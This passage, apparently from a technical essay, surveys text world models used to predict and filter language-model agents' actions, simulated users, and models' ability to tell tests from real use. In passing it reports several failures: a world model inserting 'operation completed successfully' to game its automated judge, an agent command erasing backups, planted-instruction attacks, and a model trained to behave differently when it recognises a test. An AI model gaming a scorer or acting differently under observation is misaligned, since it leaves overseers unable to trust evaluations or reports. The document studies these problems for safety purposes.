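Researchers can also test language models' predictions directly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, tested models on 2,170 steps that agents had taken in real software, such as command-line terminals, search engines and phone apps. Each model received the history and the next action, then predicted the software's response. An automated judge scored the prediction out of 100 by comparing it with the real response.

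GPT-5.4 scored 58.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.8 without special training for this task. General-purpose models can therefore predict much of how software responds, but they also get much of it wrong. They were weakest on factual accuracy. No model scored above 38 on search results, while the best score on software engineering was 68. Newer models may do better.

The Qwen team also trained two *text world models*, language models that predict what a computer environment would output after an action. Formally, the model $f_\theta$ predicts

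$$\hat o_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\, o_{\leq t},\, a_{\leq t}),$$

where $c$ describes the environment, and $o_{\leq t}$ and $a_{\leq t}$ are the observations and actions so far. Training used more than 10 million recorded interactions. The larger model scored 58.7, about 4 points more than the model it was based on.

During training, the model learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully" into its predictions, because they raised its score from the automated judge. The team responded by basing part of the score on exact checks. Inserting such phrases to raise a score would be especially dangerous in a model that decides whether a command is safe to run.

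### Checking an action before taking it

A text world model can serve as a safety filter that checks predicted consequences in words instead of distances and speeds. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) builds such a filter for agents that operate a computer. In its motivating example, an agent upgrades a computer's main copy of the Python language to make one project run. The project then runs, but the upgrade breaks system services that depend on the old version.

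SafePred works as follows:

1. A language model turns safety documents into a list of rules.
2. For each action that the agent proposes, another language model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task.
3. The same model lists any rules that these consequences would break, and a formula turns the list into a risk score.
4. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and revises both its action and its plan.

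The long-term prediction is a general description, such as "this will make later changes impossible to undo". Chen and colleagues avoided step-by-step rollouts because errors build up in them.

They tested the system on two benchmarks, using an agent based on GPT-4o and a general-purpose model, Qwen3-Max, as the predictor. OS-Harm includes both planted instructions and tasks in which the agent may do damage on its own. WASP consists of attacks that plant instructions on web pages.

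| Benchmark and measure | No filter | SafePred |
|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, followed the safety rules | 87.0% | 99.0% |
| OS-Harm, completed the task | 22.0% | 35.0% |
| WASP, followed the safety rules | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| WASP, completed the task | 63.1% | 97.6% |

SafePred made the agent both safer and more useful, which few filters do. But most of the safety gain came from resisting planted instructions, and that may not require accurate predictions of what an action will do.

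The 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks are closer to well-intentioned harm. The agent followed the rules in 41 of them without a filter and in all 44 with SafePred. With a simple safety prompt, it also followed them in all 44 but completed only one task. SafePred's overall totals imply that the agent completed 11 of these tasks with it, compared with 10 without a filter. The paper gives a higher completion rate for SafePred, 35%, which does not fit those totals. The rule-following results also depend on a language model's judgment. SafePred is promising, but an improvement on three tasks is very little evidence that it prevents delayed harm.

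The filter also increased the average running time from 79 to 233 seconds and nearly doubled the amount of text the models processed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter depends on accurate predictions, since optimistic ones may let through actions that cause long-term harm. Letting the agent revise its action until the predictor approves adds to this risk, as it would with any checker that a planner can try repeatedly.

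### Where text world models fail

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an agent relies on a text world model to approve its commands. Its opening example is a script that cleans up after building a program by deleting the contents of a folder called "bin" in the project's workspace. The script finds the workspace through a variable, a named value stored on the computer.

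On GitHub Actions, a service that builds software automatically, this variable always contains the workspace's location. The world model predicts a harmless clean-up, as if the same were true here. But the agent is working on a developer's machine, where nobody has set the variable. The command line replaces an unset variable with nothing, so the address becomes "/bin", and the script deletes the essential programs that the operating system keeps there.

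The agent's goal is sound, and its belief is true on many other machines. The agent could use one short command to check whether the variable is set.

To measure such failures, the researchers had a free language model write 700 short scripts, 100 in each of seven categories. They tested the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model, which has 35 billion parameters, and Meta's Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion. Each model had to predict what a script's output and *exit code* would be after 30 seconds. The exit code is a number that indicates whether the script succeeded. The researchers then ran every script in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it could do no damage, and counted only exact matches as correct.

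| What the scripts tested | Qwen, exit code | Qwen, output | CWM, exit code | CWM, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code that looks like something else | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Planted instructions | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Running time | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Chance and timing | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Knowledge of particular versions | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
| State of the machine or network | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
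| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

Of the 700 scripts, 612 finished successfully, so a model that always predicted success would have had an overall exit-code score of 87%. Qwen scored only slightly higher than that, and CWM scored lower.

Both models were biased towards predicting success and did worst at recognising failures, which a filter must do to be useful. Qwen predicted the right exit code for 97% of the scripts that succeeded but only 31% of those that ended in an error, though there were just 13 such scripts. Another 75 scripts ran out of time or memory, and Qwen was right on 49% of them. CWM was right on 8% of the errors and 1% of the scripts that ran out of time or memory.

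Their estimates of running time were especially poor. The researchers reran the scripts for this test with a one-hour limit, and both models underestimated the time in 95% of cases. About a fifth of the scripts had not finished after an hour, yet CWM predicted less than one second for 90% of those.

The researchers designed the scripts to be difficult, so these percentages are not error rates for ordinary work. CWM also had to use instructions written for Qwen. Neither score measures harm directly. A predicted output may be wrong only about the time of day, while a command that deletes the wrong folder can still report success. When the paper appeared, the researchers knew of no publicly available agent that relied on a world model in this way.

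### Errors that more training cannot remove

Better training could fix some of these failures. Qwen was already good at ignoring planted instructions and at noticing code that only resembled a familiar procedure. In one test, a small mistake made a search procedure run forever. Qwen noticed this, while CWM predicted the output of a correct version. Failures on very long outputs should also have a technical fix. Asked to simulate a script that prints "hello" a million times, Qwen printed it 18,380 times and never gave an exit code.

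Other failures came from missing information about the machine. One script checked a network connection called "eth0". Both models predicted that it was active, as it would be on a typical computer, but the sandbox had no such connection. Another script used an option added to a standard disk tool in 2026. Both models recognized the option, but the sandbox ran an older version of the tool, so the command failed. More training on recent software could have made this error more likely.

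Such mistakes reflect *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks with more information. Here the missing information is specific to one computer, so it has to come from that computer. Imgrund and colleagues recommend giving the world model details such as the operating system and its version, and letting it look up more when needed. The agent can also look up a changing value, such as the date, before the simulation, but it must then use the same value in the real run, or the simulation and the real run may still differ.

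Chance and running time are harder to predict. If three processes race to write one letter each, the order can change between runs, so no single prediction can be reliably correct. Running the simulation several times can reveal that the result varies, but language models are poor at imitating randomness. No method can predict how long every program will run, because it would also solve the *halting problem*, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. A time limit keeps a program from running forever and requires no prediction, but stopping a program halfway can leave files in an unexpected state.

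### What software makes easier

An agent that works on a computer often doesn't need to predict what a command will do. Engineers can copy the computer's files and settings exactly, run the command on the copy, and look at the result. Roboticists can't do this, because no copy of a road has exactly the same friction as the original. Running the clean-up script on an exact copy of the developer's machine would have revealed the unset variable immediately.

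However, the sandbox has to copy the machine where the script will run. A sandbox set up like GitHub Actions would contain the variable, so the script would pass. Engineers would then repeat the error in the world model, and the passing test would make them more confident in it.

Backups are another advantage, because a deleted file can be restored if a copy exists somewhere the agent cannot reach. At PocketOS, the agent's command erased the backups along with the database. Backups also cannot undo anything that has already left the machine, such as an email, a payment or a published program that others have installed.

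Software also makes it easier to find out whether a false belief caused the harm. Researchers can rerun an agent with one fact corrected, as Anthropic did after its security incidents, but they can't rerun a real road accident this way.

The Qwen team argues that text world models are useful even when real environments exist. They can stand in for systems that engineers cannot copy, such as another company's private software, and for operations that nobody can undo. They can also produce unusual conditions on request. But these are often the cases where nobody can check the model's predictions against reality beforehand.

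### Worlds without a short list of parameters

Bjelonic and colleagues described a robot's joints with 49 numbers. No such list exists for the environments of a language-model agent, which can differ in their software versions, permissions, file contents, company rules and what a folder's name means. Engineers therefore cannot apply domain randomization simply by choosing a range for each parameter.

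A text world model lets them describe the variation in words instead. In one instruction, the Qwen team asks for a computer with only 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large installation downloads normally and then fails while unpacking. Another condition is a search tool that returns only part of the answer, so the agent has to keep looking. Such descriptions can cover far more than a list of numbers, but a person or a model still has to think of each condition.

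Several teams have trained agents in this way:

- The Qwen team used its world model to simulate 4,000 environments for a general-purpose assistant. Agents trained in them improved on two separate benchmarks. In other experiments, adding deliberately difficult conditions produced better agents than training in real environments alone.
- *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025) expanded a small set of examples into many simulated tasks. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on them, did better than GPT-4o on customer-service tests for an airline and a shop.
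- *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) trained agents first on synthetic experience and then in the real environment, much as roboticists do. Its authors also derived a lower bound on how much training on synthetic experience alone improves the agent in the real environment, provided that the policy changes only gradually.

Training a world model on one kind of software may also improve its predictions about others. When the Qwen team used only terminal commands in the final stage of a model's training, its score rose from 20 to 32 for predicting search results and from 52 to 64 for software engineering. The team sees this as evidence that the model has general knowledge about how environments respond. However, the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, so part of them may come from learning what style of answer the judge scores highly.

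These results suggest that training in varied simulations can improve language-model agents, though the results measure completed tasks rather than damage. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that synthetic environments are still simpler and narrower than real ones, and that agents can learn habits that work only in synthetic environments. Even the customer-service tests are partly artificial, because another language model plays the customer.

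### People are harder to copy than computers

For an agent that serves people, the user is part of the environment. The agent has to predict what a request means, what the user has left out and how they will react. Developers usually test this with simulated users, because testing with real ones is slow and expensive.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.2 agent on 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, first with 451 people playing the customers and then with 31 simulated users. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, succeeding in 77.8% of tasks with the easiest one.

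The simulated customers were too helpful. A real person might write only that they need to return something, while a simulated one might give a name, an email address, an order number and a date in the first message. About 29% of real people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of those from GPT-4o, which was also polite three times as often. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulated users tended to suggest another approach. An agent that has dealt only with such customers gets little practice asking what someone means before it acts.

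More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues told one model how real customers behave. Its conversations became more realistic in some ways, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

The automatic scoring, which checked whether the shop's or airline's database ended in the expected state, also had problems. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and a third of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. The participants were also paid to play a role, so customers with their own money at stake may differ even more from the simulations.

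Simulated users can give nearly the same average success rate as real people but large errors on some groups of tasks. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which a GPT-4o agent's success rate with simulated users ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45% of the time. But on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the real rate was 39%, and on those with a simulated rate of zero, it was 31%. Part of the second difference is due to selection, because the researchers chose tasks on which the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, and it might have succeeded in a sixth.

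The simulation's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20 percentage points) than for speakers of Standard American English (12 points). The agent succeeded in 39% of tasks with the first group and 51% with the second, and developers who tested only with simulated users would have missed this gap. Replacing the simulated user with a different model changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Developers can check for this warning sign without recruiting anyone.

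Predicting the effects of advice on a whole society is harder still. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to describe chains of events that could follow from a piece of advice and how those events would affect different groups of people. Another model used these descriptions to improve the advice. The revised answers did better on safety benchmarks, but the benchmarks did not test whether the described events would happen.

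### When an agent may be in a test

A language-model agent may have to judge whether its surroundings are real, which robots do not normally have to do. The judgment matters because deleting a database harms nobody if the database is simulated. Whether the surroundings are real is a hidden fact about the world, like the friction of a road, and an agent can mistake a real system for a simulation or the reverse.

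*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models read 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions about which kind each one was. A model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, counting ties as half, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and within each company's series the newest model did best.

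This study asked models to classify transcripts, but did not measure whether they consider the question during their own work or whether the answer affects what they do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It also describes a model trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. When researchers adjusted the model's internal activity, it behaved in the test as it did with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, also distinguishes recognising a test from acting differently because of it.

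A test can mislead evaluators because a language model may behave better than usual if it knows that people are watching, or worse if it thinks that its actions have no consequences. Robot tests can also give false results, for example when a simulator uses the wrong friction value, but the error does not come from the robot recognizing the test and changing its behavior.

An agent that mistakes reality for a test may do real damage, as in the security exercises where Anthropic's instructions wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation. Mistaking a test for reality is far less serious, because the agent may only be too cautious and lose some points.

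Observation may not correct an agent that mistakes the real world for a simulation, because a good simulation is supposed to look real. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, when automated scanners installed the malicious software that Mythos 5 had published, the model took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise. More realistic simulators help evaluators by making tests harder for an agent to notice, but they also make it easier for the agent to explain away signs that its surroundings are real.

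An agent can act safely without settling the question. Suppose an action earns 1 point for completing the task and does damage worth $L$ points if the system is real. If the agent thinks this has probability $p$, the action is worthwhile only if

$$pL < 1.$$

If the damage would be 1,000 times as large as the benefit, the agent should act only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the system is simulated. An agent that simply acted on the more likely possibility would go ahead at 51%.

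Some tests require actions that would be harmful in reality, such as breaking into a computer. An agent that treated every system as real could not take part in them, so evaluators can give it a list of the machines it may attack and block its access to all others. The agent then only has to check whether a machine is on the list, which is much easier than working out whether the machine is real.

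Training can undermine this caution. An agent trained only in simulations never does real damage by assuming that its surroundings are fake, so it may never learn to avoid that assumption. Developers cannot let it damage real systems to teach it otherwise, but they can penalise it for exceeding its permissions in every simulation, including those it could easily recognise as simulations.
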